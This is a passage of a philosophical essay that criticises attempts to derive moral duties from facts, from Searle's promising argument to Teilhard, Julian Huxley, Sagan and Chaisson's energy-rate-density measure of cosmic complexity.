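2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

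Searle thought that promising is taking on an obligation, and that anyone who doubts the later steps doesn't know what a promise is. In a longer paper, also called *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden observes that the derivation therefore depends on the meanings of words, like the argument about Fritz. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't refute Hume, who was talking only about logic. It would refute the stronger claim that no link of meaning connects facts with values.

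Judith and James Thomson objected that people sometimes ought to break promises. If Jones has promised to pay Smith but needs the money to save a relative from starving, he probably ought not to pay. Searle therefore has to add "other things being equal", which seems to mean that no more important duty conflicts with the promise, and that looks like a moral premise. Pigden thinks Searle could answer this objection by moving the condition into the conclusion. The conclusion would then be "Jones ought to pay, unless something cancels or outweighs his promise", which is still a substantial moral claim.

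R. M. Hare made what seems to be the more serious objection, that the facts show only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. Similarly, by the code of dueling, a gentleman who had accepted a challenge ought to fight, but he could understand the code perfectly and conclude that he ought not to. To show that he ought to fight, and not just that the code requires it, we have to add that people ought to obey the code. Most of us already think people should keep their promises, so we don't notice Searle adding that people ought to follow the rules of promising.

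Pigden sides with Hare. Even if Hare were wrong, Searle's derivation would do little to help someone derive values from cosmic or evolutionary trends. It requires an institution with rules and a person who knowingly does something that counts as taking on a duty, and nobody has taken on a duty to evolution in this way.

### "It's only natural"

People also use "naturalistic fallacy" for the everyday argument that something is good because it is natural or bad because it is unnatural. The historian Daston gives examples in *The Naturalistic Fallacy Is Modern*. Medieval rulers argued that most people should serve the nobility and clergy, as hands and feet naturally serve the head and heart. In the late nineteenth century, opponents of higher education for women said that women were naturally wives and mothers. Both sides have appealed to nature in debates over same-sex marriage and genetically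 modified crops. People can find animal examples to support almost any opinion, since albatrosses are monogamous but red-winged blackbirds are polygamous, and chimpanzees live in hierarchies while bonobos are more equal.

An appeal to nature needn't involve the mistake Moore described or the one Hume described. A woman who prefers a traditional food because people have eaten it for a thousand years may only mean that it is probably safe. She could be wrong about the food, but she hasn't defined "good" as "natural", and she has an ordinary reason to want safe food.

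According to Daston, philosophers were regularly confusing Moore's fallacy with Hume's point by the 1930s. Frankena tried to separate them in 1939, with little success. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called "naturalistic fallacy" a "spectacular misnomer". Moore's supposed mistake has no special connection with nature, and it is a false belief about what goodness is rather than a bad inference.

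The label also makes it harder to see what is wrong with particular arguments. In *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, Teehan and diCarlo (2004) call an argument by the philosopher Michael Levin a variation of the naturalistic fallacy. Levin argued in 1984 that homosexuality is abnormal because it uses parts of the body for something they did not evolve to do. He said that evolution makes creatures enjoy what is good for them, so people who use their bodies in other ways will probably be less happy. But he got from "unnatural" to "bad" through a bridge premise that few people would dispute, that it is unwise to do what makes us unhappy.

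Levin's mistake is factual, and Teehan and diCarlo identify it themselves. Some people don't find the sex that Levin considers natural to be rewarding, so by his own standard they ought not to have it. He also exempts celibate priests, although they leave the same supposed desire unfulfilled. The problem is his claim about gay people's happiness, which he had no good reason to believe. A reader told only that Levin committed the naturalistic fallacy will look for a mistake in logic instead.

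### Richards's evolved rule

Robert J. Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, openly tried to cross the is–ought gap in a 1986 article, "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics". He restated the argument later that year in "Justification Through Biological Faith", a reply to five critics. He asks readers to grant that natural selection, acting on families and groups, has made human beings care about the good of their community, help people in distress at some cost to themselves, and approve of others who do the same. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but wants to show that moral conclusions follow if it is true.

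Part of the original defense relied on the "ought" of expectation, as in "The kettle ought to boil soon". A biologist can infer an "ought" of that kind from facts, but it only expresses a prediction. It doesn't recommend anything, even when it is about what people do, as in "The burglars ought to be out of the house by now".

Richards's more interesting argument compares morality with logic. He thinks people evolved to reason by rules such as modus ponens, which takes them from "If A then B" and "A" to "B". He suggests they also evolved a practical rule that takes them from "This action enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". A woman who sees a drowning child can then conclude that she ought to try to save him without any moral premise, just as she can use modus ponens without stating it as a premise.

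The rule has the same effect in the argument as the premise "People ought to do whatever enhances the community good", and it needs the same defense. Edgar Morscher (2016) makes the general point in *The Descriptive-Normative Dichotomy and the So Called Naturalistic Fallacy*, using the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Some systems of logic include this principle as a law. People who use them don't have to state it as a premise, but they do have to justify using a logic that contains it.

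A rule isn't justified just because it evolved. Suppose people also evolved to reason from "He is a stranger" to "I ought to keep him out". By Richards's argument, someone who turned away a refugee on this basis would commit no fallacy. The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected, much as T. H. Huxley had, that murderous impulses evolved too. Richards replied that different selection pressures had produced them. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why one kind of pressure produces duties and the other doesn't. He had already defined a moral act as one done intentionally out of regard for the community. This definition makes altruism the moral motive, and evolution explains only how we came to have it.

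Another critic, William Hughes, said that the comparison with logic fails because rational people all accept the basic rules of logic but disagree about basic moral principles. Richards answered by citing an experiment on scientists who had no formal training in logic. When the researchers showed them the rules in schematic form, 11% failed to recognize modus ponens as valid, and almost 60% failed to recognize modus tollens, the inference from "If A then B" and "not B" to "not A". So people can miss a sound rule in logic as well as in ethics. This is a fair answer to Hughes, but it also weakens Richards's own argument. If modus tollens is valid even though most of these scientists didn't see it, its validity doesn't depend on what people are disposed to accept. Likewise, a moral rule is no sounder because evolution has disposed us to accept it.

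When someone questions altruism itself, Richards falls back on the more general rule that a creature ought to act the way it fundamentally is. He holds that human beings are fundamentally altruistic, so they ought to be altruistic. But he also says that evolution has produced "man the warrior". If he thinks warlike urges are not fundamental, he needs a reason other than their origin, since they evolved too.

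Richards thinks we ultimately justify such rules, in ethics as in logic, by showing that they fit the parts of our experience we are most confident about. This is a sensible method, but the evidence for the rule is then our conviction that we should save the child, which we had before we heard about group selection. In one of his own examples, people lose the last of their altruism and adopt "if it feels good, do it" as their highest moral principle, and he says they would be moral "in name only". If evolution were the source of the value, he would have to say instead that morality had changed.

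### Ethics as problem solving

Teehan and diCarlo are answering the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that science deals with facts and religion with questions of value, partly because no "ought" follows from an "is". They merge Hume's point with Moore's, as Gould did, but they see that it applies equally to religion, so Gould can't use it to exclude only biologists from ethics. "This expresses ultimate reality, so it is morally right" needs a further premise, just as "This is the organ's natural function, so we ought to use it that way" does.

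Their own view, which comes from Dewey, is that the universe contains no values apart from creatures with needs and desires, and that moral problems arise when those desires conflict with circumstances or with one another. To call an action good is to judge that it will resolve such a problem. If someone asks, "This resolves the problem, but is it good?", they reply that he is either repeating himself or asking for a closer look, such as whether it will cause worse problems later or frustrate "other significant interests". Evolutionary science can help by showing why people want what they do. Curry, who defends an evolutionary version of Hume's ethics based on human desires, likewise reviews several versions of the naturalistic fallacy and finds that none of them rules out this approach.

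Suppose two families in a village could end a long feud by jointly blaming a friendless outsider and driving him away. Only the outsider would be worse off. Teehan and diCarlo would surely say that his interests matter too, but facts about what ends feuds don't show this. To show it, they need a premise like "everyone's interests matter", which is very plausible.

It also gives no support to deriving values from trends. For Teehan and diCarlo, as in the use of evolution that Moore accepted, biology describes the creatures whose problems we are trying to solve. If selection turned out to favor feuding, they would treat that tendency as part of the problem.

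### Putting the premise in

Anyone can close the gap in a trend argument by stating the missing premise, that people ought to promote whatever nature tends toward. The argument is then valid by Hume's standard, so "You can't get an ought from an is" is a weak reply to someone willing to state that premise. The reply would also count against much good advice. "The well is contaminated, so you ought not to drink from it" leaves out the premise that you ought not to drink what will make you ill. People readily accept that premise when it is stated, but the premise about nature's tendencies brings to mind counterexamples such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

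The defender has to support the bridge premise, and more facts about nature won't be enough, because any argument for an "ought" needs an "ought" (or something like it) among its premises. She has to start from other values that people already hold and show that the bridge premise fits or explains them. The same is true of the advice about the well, which rests on the view that illness is bad. Hume's principle doesn't show that the bridge premise is false, so the critic still needs cases in which it gives the wrong answer or a reason to think that tendencies don't matter.

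## Evolution becoming conscious of itself

The biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson and the first head of UNESCO, thought people could find support for the bridge premise in themselves. Evolution has produced beings who understand it, and he believed this gives them the job of carrying it on. *Transhumanism* opens with his claim that "the universe is becoming conscious of itself" in a few human beings. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, borrowed Huxley's description of man as evolution become conscious of itself. In 1980 the American astronomer Carl Sagan presented a similar idea to a very large television audience.

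The reasoning they share goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution has produced creatures with more and more awareness.
2. Human beings know this, and what they do will largely decide what happens next.
3. So human beings are responsible for whether awareness goes on rising.
4. So they ought to make sure that it does.

The first two lines describe our position in nature, and the last states a duty. The argument moves from description to duty in the third line, where "responsible" has two meanings. It can mean only that something makes the difference, as when faulty wiring is responsible for a fire. It can also mean that someone has a duty, as a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers. Our position in nature makes us responsible in the first sense, but the conclusion requires the second.

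A geneticist who carries the gene for Huntington's disease, which slowly destroys the brain, may know how the gene came down through her family and that each of her children will have a 50% chance of inheriting it. She understands the process and can decide whether it continues, but nobody would tell her that she therefore has a duty to pass the gene on. Huxley would answer that awareness is worth passing on and Huntington's disease isn't. That is true, but she could make that judgment without knowing which of the two had been spreading.

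### Sagan's debt to the cosmos

In the first episode of *Cosmos*, Sagan tells viewers that "we are a way for the cosmos to know itself" (Amara transcript). In the last episode, he describes how hydrogen atoms became people over 15 billion years, and says this may sound like a myth but is "simply a description of the evolution of the cosmos" (organism.earth transcript). Soon afterward he speaks of an obligation, and in the companion book, *Cosmos* (1980), he likewise writes that we have a duty to survive, owed to the cosmos as well as to ourselves.

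Sagan doesn't explain how the description leads to the obligation. We can owe something to people who meant to help us, or to anyone our actions might hurt. The cosmos did not mean to help us, and nearly all of it would go on exactly as before if we died out. A few people's knowledge of astronomy doesn't mean that the cosmos knows itself, any more than one Denver resident's knowledge of Greek means that Denver knows Greek, so we can't assume that the cosmos would lose self-knowledge without us.

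Sagan had ordinary reasons for wanting us to survive. He was worried about nuclear war, and in the last episode he says civilization is close to failing at its most important task, protecting its citizens' lives and well-being. He also calls aggression, submission to leaders and hostility to outsiders "dangerous evolutionary baggage", and hopes compassion and intelligence will prevail over them. Evolution produced both sets of traits, so he must be choosing between them by their effects on people.

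### Teilhard and the Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea its most elaborate form in *The Phenomenon of Man*, written between 1938 and 1940 and published in 1955, after his death. He starts from the rule that nothing entirely new ever appears, so whatever exists now must have existed earlier in some dim form. Since human beings are conscious, he infers that even molecules must have a trace of consciousness.

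Everything therefore has an outside, which scientists study, and an inside. Teilhard gives the inside its own "radial" energy, in addition to the "tangential" energy that physicists measure. In his view, as matter becomes more complex on the outside, it becomes more conscious on the inside. EBSCO's *Teilhard de Chardin Attempts to Reconcile Religion and Evolution* describes this link as a cosmic law. Teilhard judges how conscious an animal is by its nervous system.

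Teilhard thinks that a few million years ago some primates suddenly became able to reflect on their own thoughts, much as water that has been heating one degree at a time suddenly boils. Thought then spread over the earth as a new layer, which he calls the noosphere, after the Greek word for mind. Sherman, in *An Ever Diverse Pair*, quotes his description: "A glow ripples outward from the first spark of conscious reflection."

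In a later essay, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, Teilhard argues that evolution did not stop when human beings appeared. He thinks the process that organized matter into living things is now organizing humanity across the planet. He expects it to end in a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point, in which love will unite people without erasing their differences. He also thinks Omega already exists. According to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, an account of his religious thought, he believed Omega was Christ.

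If God supplies the goal, the argument has a different shape:

1. God made the world in order to unite conscious beings with himself.
2. The rise of complexity and consciousness is the way he is doing it.
3. People ought to help carry out God's purposes.
4. So people ought to help carry on the rise of consciousness.

The third line of this argument is a bridge premise, and the purpose it mentions belongs to someone. An atheist will reject the argument but can see how it is supposed to work. Hume would not object to its logic, because its premises already contain an "ought".

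The trend matters less to Teilhard's argument than it seems to. For him, it is a sign of what God wants, and God's purpose, or the love in which it ends, makes the goal good. If paleontologists proved that intelligence was a fluke, Teilhard would have to give up his account of God's method but could still believe in the goal.

The sign is also hard to interpret without already knowing the answer. According to a well-known story, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane concluded from the number of beetle species that the Creator must be very fond of beetles. Teilhard looks at brains instead because he already believes that God wants creatures who can know and love him.

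### Medawar's review

Towers, in *Teilhard de Chardin*, reports that *The Phenomenon of Man* was a best-seller in France and that several English critics named the translation their book of the year. The British immunologist Peter Medawar, who had recently won a Nobel Prize, thought most of the book was nonsense. In a 1961 review, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, he called its argument "feeble" and "abominably expressed".

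Medawar's most serious charge was that Teilhard cheated with words. Teilhard asked people to read the book as a scientific treatise, yet he used "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. In the book, consciousness is sometimes a kind of energy, sometimes a dimension, and sometimes a substance made of particles. Teilhard also wrote that complexity increases in geometrical progression from simple animals to higher ones. Medawar objected that complexity is not the sort of quantity that can double, as in the progression 2, 4, 8, 16.

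Medawar also found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main track. Teilhard's evidence was the growth of nervous systems, but plants don't have any, and insects were a problem for his theory. Medawar mocked it as a theory that holds in every line of descent "except only in those in which it does not occur". Tracing the ancestors of the brainiest living animal will show that brains have grown, but starting with the giraffe would make an equally good case that longer necks are evolution's main track.

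Medawar accepted that a fertilized human egg is "higher" than a bacterium in the sense that it contains richer genetic instructions, but he thought it silly to treat the amount of instruction as a measure of consciousness. A fertilized egg has no brain and presumably isn't aware of anything.

These are mostly reasons to doubt that the trend exists, but Medawar's other complaint would matter even if it did. He thought Teilhard and Huxley were wrong to treat the evolution of living things and the development of human culture as one continuous process. A gene spreads when its carriers leave more offspring, whereas a theorem spreads when someone teaches it, even if neither the teacher nor the pupil ever has children. A woman who founds a school may be doing something excellent, but she isn't continuing the process that produced her brain, which would require her to leave many descendants.

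Teilhard and Huxley could reply that they meant "evolution" in a broader sense. Medawar thought they had stretched the word to cover everything that isn't "immobile in time". In that sense, a collapsing civilization also carries on evolution.

Near the start of his review, Medawar quotes Teilhard's aphorism that "the best guarantee that a thing should happen" is that we find it vitally necessary. Teilhard infers what will happen from what we need, which reverses the usual argument from trends. The reversed argument also fails, because people don't always get what they vitally need. Sailors adrift without water, for example, sometimes die of thirst.

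### Julian Huxley's version without God

Julian Huxley, who did not believe in God, wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's book. He admired Teilhard's view of evolution but couldn't follow him in reconciling it with the supernatural side of Christianity. Medawar pointed out that the book was about this reconciliation. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was kinder to Teilhard, but complained in a 1960 review that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) excerpts the review.

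Huxley's account has no God whose purposes he could appeal to, so he needs another bridge premise. He had looked for one in *Evolutionary Ethics*, the Romanes lecture he gave at Oxford in June 1943, fifty years after his grandfather's. Both lectures later appeared in Huxley and Huxley's *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (1947).

Huxley began with an account of conscience taken from psychoanalysis. A small child loves its mother but is also furious with her when she thwarts it. This conflict produces guilt, which the child later feels about whatever it learns to call wrong. Huxley thought this explained why duty feels absolute and why people can feel certain of mistaken moral beliefs. He therefore wanted a standard outside conscience, and he turned to the direction of evolution.

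Huxley acknowledged that evolution had gone in many directions, but he called the one that leads to higher levels of organization and new kinds of experience "the most desirable direction". He concluded that it is right "to realize ever new possibilities in evolution", especially those that people value for their own sake. But tapeworms are as much a product of evolution as people are. If Huxley chose one direction because it was the most desirable, he must already have had some idea of what was desirable, so he can't have derived that idea from the direction he chose.

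In *Transhumanism*, too, Huxley first says that man's responsibility is to act as an "agent for the rest of the world" in realizing its potentialities. He then reduces this to realizing human possibilities, without explaining why he leaves out the rest of the world. Torture is also a human possibility, so he needs a way to choose which possibilities to realize. He says that people will start from "new premises", such as that understanding and enjoyment are ends in themselves and that ugly towns are immoral because beauty is indispensable.

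These premises are attractive, but the essay does not derive them from evolution, and one of them goes against natural selection. Huxley wanted to restrain population growth because he cared more about how well people lived than about how many descendants they left.

### Whose purpose is it?

The comparison with a managing director may make Huxley's duty look better founded than it is. A director answers to owners and an agent acts on somebody's behalf, but the beetles and mountains for which Huxley makes us agents did not appoint us. He wrote "as if", so he knew he was using a metaphor, but by the end of the essay he refers to "our cosmic duty" without qualification.

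In the 1943 lecture, Huxley was more careful and advised against using the word "purpose" unless someone has a conscious aim. By that rule, evolution had no purpose before there were minds. A daughter can finish the house her father was building because he had plans that she can learn, but natural selection had no plans for us to carry out.

Huxley could say that evolution has had purposes since human beings appeared, because we are part of evolution and we have purposes. But then its purposes are just ours, including those of people who want humanity to stay as it is. If everyone came to agree with them, evolution would have decided to stop, in the only sense in which it can decide anything, and staying as we are would not go against its direction.

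### Broad's objection

C. D. Broad reviewed the 1943 lecture at length in *Mind* in 1944. He granted, as Moore had, that knowledge of evolution can help people get what they already think is good, but he objected that it can't show them which things are good in themselves. To say that a kind of experience appeared late in evolution, or that evolution tends toward it, is only to describe its history.

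A historian might show that chess came at the end of a long line of increasingly complicated board games. This history could help someone who loves complicated games design another, but it would give someone who prefers checkers no reason to change her mind. If she asked why complicated games were better, the historian couldn't answer by describing the history in more detail.

Broad's distinction also applies to Huxley's account of childhood guilt, which may explain where our horror of cruelty came from without showing whether cruelty is wrong. It applies equally to his adult feelings about higher organization, since they also have origins.

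The lecture contains material for a better bridge premise. Huxley observes that some of the matter in the universe, now in human form, finds certain experiences valuable in themselves. One could argue from this as follows:

1. Nothing can be good for anyone unless someone is aware.
2. So awareness makes it possible for things to be good for someone.
3. So we have a reason to preserve awareness and increase it.

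Without awareness, nothing can be good or bad for anyone, so a world with more awareness can contain more misery as well as more joy. T. H. Huxley thought that suffering increased as animals became more highly organized. If he was right, rising awareness could make things worse. To rule this out, Julian Huxley has to say which kinds of awareness are good, and he names understanding, enjoyment and a well-integrated personality. He could have made that judgment even if awareness had appeared once by accident and never increased, so it does not depend on an evolutionary trend.

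### What the story can do for people who already care

Huxley and Sagan may not have needed to derive a duty from evolution. Most of their readers already thought that understanding, love and enjoyment were good. Such readers may act differently when they learn how long creatures capable of these things took to appear, and that people can now destroy them.

A man who has always liked the stream behind his house may learn that it contains the last population of a certain fish. He now has a much stronger reason not to pour paint into the water, though he hasn't acquired a new value. Awareness may be just as hard to replace. It took a very long time to reach its present form on earth, and we don't know whether it exists anywhere else, so a nuclear war might destroy it permanently. These facts should matter to anyone who cares about awareness.

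The story can also motivate people. They often find it hard to make sacrifices for strangers who won't be born for three hundred years, and it may help to see themselves as part of a long history that those strangers will continue. Huxley includes "the welfare of the generations to come" in our cosmic duty, and the word "cosmic" might move a reader who was indifferent to "duty to future generations".

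This seems to be the best defense of the idea, but it requires giving up the claim that the trend is a source of value. If awareness had been declining for a million years, people who care about it would have at least as much reason to protect it, and probably more. The defense also gives no reason to care about awareness to someone who doesn't already. A defender can only point her to examples of it and see whether she changes her mind.

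Even people who care about awareness can draw different conclusions from the story, depending on whose awareness they care about. Huxley imagined "man remaining man, but transcending himself", while the computer scientist Richard Sutton describes cosmic stages in which machines that people design come next. Someone who values awareness wherever it occurs might welcome Sutton's next stage if the machines were aware, while someone who loves human beings in particular might not. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson leaves awareness out and measures the rise by the energy that flows through things.

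## Energy rate density and the value of rising complexity

Spencer gave no unit for the breadth of a life, and Medawar objected that complexity is not the sort of quantity that can double. But Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes measuring a thing's complexity by the free energy that flows through each gram of it every second. He calls this energy rate density and expresses it in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g). One watt per kilogram equals 10,000 erg/s/g.

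A numerical measure of complexity makes it much easier to check the claim that rising complexity is good, because we can look up the scores and see whether we agree with them.

### The measure and the curve

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs every second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 erg/s/g. A 70 kg adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, which is nearly 2 watts per kilogram, or about 20,000 erg/s/g. That is about ten thousand times the Sun's energy rate density.

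Chaisson divides by mass because a star uses vastly more energy in total than anything alive, and he thinks living things are probably more complex than stars. He gives these typical values:

| System | Appeared (billions of years ago) | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Earth's geosphere | 4 | 75 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
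| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

His best-known graph plots these values against the time when each kind of system appeared. The curve rises slowly for billions of years, then steeply near the present. The graph doesn't show that everything is becoming more complex, since the universe is still full of galaxies and stars with very low values. Chaisson also includes only systems that helped bring about life on earth, so the graph follows the line that leads to us, just as one could trace the line that leads to giraffes.

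The curve is important in Big History, a field that studies everything from the Big Bang to modern society as a single story. In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, Solis (2023) calls Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution* arguably one of the field's founding texts, and says rising complexity is still arguably its most cited theme.

### Making "future" and "ethical" synonymous

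Chaisson was writing about ethics long before he published this table. In *Our Cosmic Heritage*, a 1988 essay in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, he calls cosmic evolution his religion and the process of change his God. He thinks people need a planetary ethics to survive now that their technology is powerful enough to destroy them. He doubts that philosophy, religion or science can supply one alone, because philosophers have become too specialized, some ten thousand faiths compete, and most scientists pay little attention to the social effects of their work. He turns to evolution as a source of ethics because philosophers, scientists and all but the most fundamentalist believers can accept it.

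A Catholic and a Buddhist can both accept that evolution happened and that stars came before planets, and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Chaisson writes that if our species is to have a future, we must make the words "future" and "ethical" synonymous. Taken alone, this sounds like moral futurism, Popper's name for the view that what is coming is right because it is coming. Chaisson seems to mean something different, that we won't have a future unless we become ethical. He proposes a "principle of cosmic selection", on which the technological civilizations that adopt a global ethics in time will survive, on any planet, and the rest will not. His argument is then roughly this:

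1. A technological civilization survives only if it adopts a global ethics.
2. We ought to survive.
3. So we ought to adopt a global ethics.

Almost everyone accepts the second line, but it doesn't come from cosmic evolution. Evolution is relevant only to the first line, which is a prediction.

The prediction is also less certain than Chaisson suggests. Suppose two planets both come close to nuclear war. On one, the nations form a tolerant federation and learn to settle their disputes. On the other, a single government takes over, drugs the population and shoots anyone who builds a bomb. Both civilizations survive for a million years. If a "global ethics" means whatever rules keep a civilization alive, the second planet has one, and the principle of cosmic selection is true but gives us no reason to prefer the federation. If the term means caring about everyone on the planet, as Chaisson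 surely intends, the second planet shows that a civilization might survive without a global ethics.

Chaisson repeats the principle eleven years later in *Ethical Evolution* (1999), where he hopes that humanity can "help ensure our selection by the cosmos for survival" and writes that "the universe may not make progress, but we most certainly do". The second remark is hard to reconcile with deriving ethics from the universe. If we make progress and the universe doesn't, we must be judging progress by some standard other than the direction of the universe's change.

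### Should we halt the machines?

Chaisson is more cautious about such language in his later work. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, says he sees no purpose and no obvious progress in the growth of complexity, though he admits he can't prove this. Near the end of the chapter, he asks whether we should try to preserve our essential humanity and halt the growth of machines, and answers that, given the natural rise of his curves, "we should not and could not". Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, gives the same answer in almost the same words.

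"Could not" is a forecast, which is odd because he insists that evolution is unpredictable. "Should not" is a judgment about what people ought to do, and the only reason he gives for it is that the curves rise. The argument therefore needs a bridge premise, such as "we should not stop whatever continues the rise of energy rate density". It is a clearer case of deriving a value from a trend than anything in his essays on ethics.

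Chaisson could have given other reasons for letting machines develop. He thinks that people and machines may come to benefit each other, and that growing complexity has improved human health, education and welfare. Those are good reasons, and people can check them. If new machines began to make most people sick and poor, these reasons would no longer hold, but energy rate density would still be rising, so Chaisson's stated reason would be as strong as before.

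### Optimal ranges

The 2014 paper also contains a more attractive idea. Chaisson says that every complex system works best within some range of energy flow. A star that releases too little energy collapses, and one that releases too much explodes. A plant can die from too little water or too much. By this standard, a nuclear war would be bad for a society even though it would release a great deal of energy.

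But the optimal range of energy rate density shows only what a system needs in order to last. A tapeworm has an optimal range, as does its host, and presumably a secret police force has one too. We have to know which systems are worth preserving before we can decide which to keep within their ranges.

The idea of an optimal range also undercuts the advice about machines. Chaisson observes that many systems grow quickly for a while and then level off. He thinks engines and aircraft may already be leveling off, and that the energy use of Toronto's residents may have stopped rising. A society that decided to keep its machines as they were could therefore stay within its optimal range indefinitely, and the only loss would be that its energy rate density stopped rising.

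Chaisson's discussion of cancer shows how prior judgments about health guide the use of the measure. He expects tumors to have a low energy rate density because he regards them as disordered, even though cancer cells consume unusually large amounts of sugar. He estimates that as a typical tumor grows from 20 to 200 thousandths of a millimeter across, its mass increases about a thousandfold, while its energy use increases only ten to a hundred times. Its energy rate density would then fall to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier value. He acknowledges that he inferred this from scattered reports and would have preferred direct measurements. If those measurements showed a high energy rate density instead, doctors would still prefer healthy tissue to tumors.

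He gives ordinary reasons for his practical advice about energy. All the energy people use eventually becomes heat. Humanity uses about 19 trillion watts, and if that figure grew by 2% a year, it would double eight times in 280 years and reach about 4,900 trillion. This is 4% of the solar power the earth absorbs, and he estimates that it would warm the surface by about 3°C. He therefore recommends solar power, since sunlight warms the earth whether or not we use it first. He wants to avoid the warming because it could bring drought and famine, which would be bad for any society, however complex.

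### Scores for things we care about

We can test the measure as a scale of value by comparing scores for things whose value we already have opinions about. All of these are Chaisson's published figures:

| | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| The Sun today | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| The Sun near its death | about 2,000 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Mouse | 40,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Daimler gasoline engine, 1899 | 220,000 |
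| MacBook laptop | 280,000 |
| *E. coli* bacterium at peak growth | 1,000,000 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 82,000,000 |

In roughly six billion years, the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and begin to swell. Its energy output will rise enormously while its mass changes much less, so its energy rate density will reach about twice that of plants. Chaisson has a good reason to call the dying Sun more complex than today's, because it will burn different fuels in separate shells around its core. But by then it will have made the Earth far too hot for anything to live on, and all the forests will be gone. Someone who valued things by their energy rate density would still have to say that the Sun had become better than a forest.

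The mouse outranks us because small animals use more energy for their weight than large ones. By the usual rule, an animal's metabolic rate increases with the three-quarters power of its mass, so its rate per gram falls with the fourth root of its mass. A 70 kg person weighs as much as 3,500 mice of 20 g each, so a mouse should score about 7.7 times as high, the fourth root of 3,500. Chaisson's figures make the gap smaller, about two to one, but don't reverse it. Replacing a person with 3,500 mice would therefore raise the energy rate density without changing the total weight. By the three-quarters rule, a five-ton elephant would score less than a twentieth as high as the mouse, though Spencer had used the elephant as his example of highly evolved conduct.

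A person's energy rate density also depends on what they are doing. Chaisson gives about 50,000 erg/s/g for playing the violin and 200,000 for riding a bicycle, and takes this as evidence that cycling is more complex, because the rider has to balance. Solis thinks the difference is due almost entirely to the large muscles in the legs, which seems right. In a comment printed with the 2012 chapter, Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, calls energy rate density the best attempt to quantify complexity he has seen, but adds that nobody will accept that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's figures make it only four times as complex, but that is hardly easier to accept. Even if cycling were more complex, that would give a violinist no reason to think it the better activity.

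### Engines, chips and brains

A gasoline engine of the kind that Daimler built in 1899 has a higher energy rate density than the human brain. Chaisson notes that people have since installed more than a billion of these engines in cars, boats and lawn mowers. He mostly accepts the measure's results for machines. He says that some machines already seem more complex than the people who built them, and than those people's brains, but he denies that they are more intelligent. He also considers advanced jets more complex than computers, partly because jets have to move in three dimensions.

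Solis, a physician, objects that this makes the argument circular. He compares it to a new blood test for heart attacks whose inventor counts everyone who tests positive as having had one. To find out whether the test works, doctors have to compare it with something else, such as an electrocardiogram. Similarly, we could trust energy rate density as evidence that a chip is more complex than a brain only if it had agreed with other ways of judging complexity in cases where we were more confident.

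Solis also finds it hard to reconcile the ranking of chips above brains with a passage in *Cosmic Evolution* where Chaisson calls the brain the "most exquisite clump of matter" we know of. The two may be consistent, because "exquisite" is praise and "complex" is supposed to be a measurement, so Chaisson can admire the brain more than the chip while thinking it less complex. But then his admiration does not come from the measure, and he seems to accept that complexity in his sense is not what makes a brain valuable.

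The scores also depend on how much of an object's mass we count. Solis reports that *Cosmic Evolution* gives a Pentium II computer chip about 10¹¹ erg/s/g (ten kilowatts per gram), some 350,000 times the score of a whole laptop. At that rate, a chip that drew thirty watts would weigh three milligrams, so the calculation presumably leaves out nearly all of the chip's mass.

The figure for human society has the same problem on a larger scale. It comes from dividing the world's energy use, about 2.6 kilowatts per person, by the weight of people's bodies. Chaisson leaves out buildings and roads because he is interested in the energy flowing through the human network. That is a defensible choice, but for cars and jets he counts the weight of the machine. If each person's share of the world's buildings, roads and machines weighed a hundred tons, including it would bring the figure for human society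 down to about 260, well below plants. It would be strange if the value of civilization depended on which weight we used.

Solis also objects that energy rate density can make an efficient system look less complex than a wasteful one. Chaisson defines the measure by free energy but, according to Solis, admits to using total energy, including what systems lose as heat. An incandescent bulb needs about 60 watts to give the light that an LED gives with 9, so if the two weigh the same, the incandescent bulb scores almost seven times as high.

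### Chaisson's replies

Chaisson answers several of these objections. He says his figures are estimates of typical values, and that the general trend matters more than the exceptions. He also thinks laboratory figures for bacteria are misleading. An *E. coli* bacterium that grew at its peak rate for a day would leave descendants weighing about as much as the earth, so bacteria must spend most of their time using energy much more slowly. He puts their average energy rate density over time between hundreds and thousands, well below ours.

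These are reasonable defenses of a measure of complexity. A rough measure can help a historian compare stars with ant colonies. But these defenses don't help someone who wants to use the measure as a guide to value, because that person has to decide particular cases. If high scores usually but not always go with value, we need to know whether the case in front of us is an exception, and to find that out we have to judge its value in some other way.

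Chaisson has to decide which surprising results to accept. He rejects total energy use as a measure because it would rank stars above living things, and he removes the high scores of bacteria by averaging. Yet he accepts that a jet is more complex than a brain. He may have good reasons for each decision, but they can't come from energy rate density itself.

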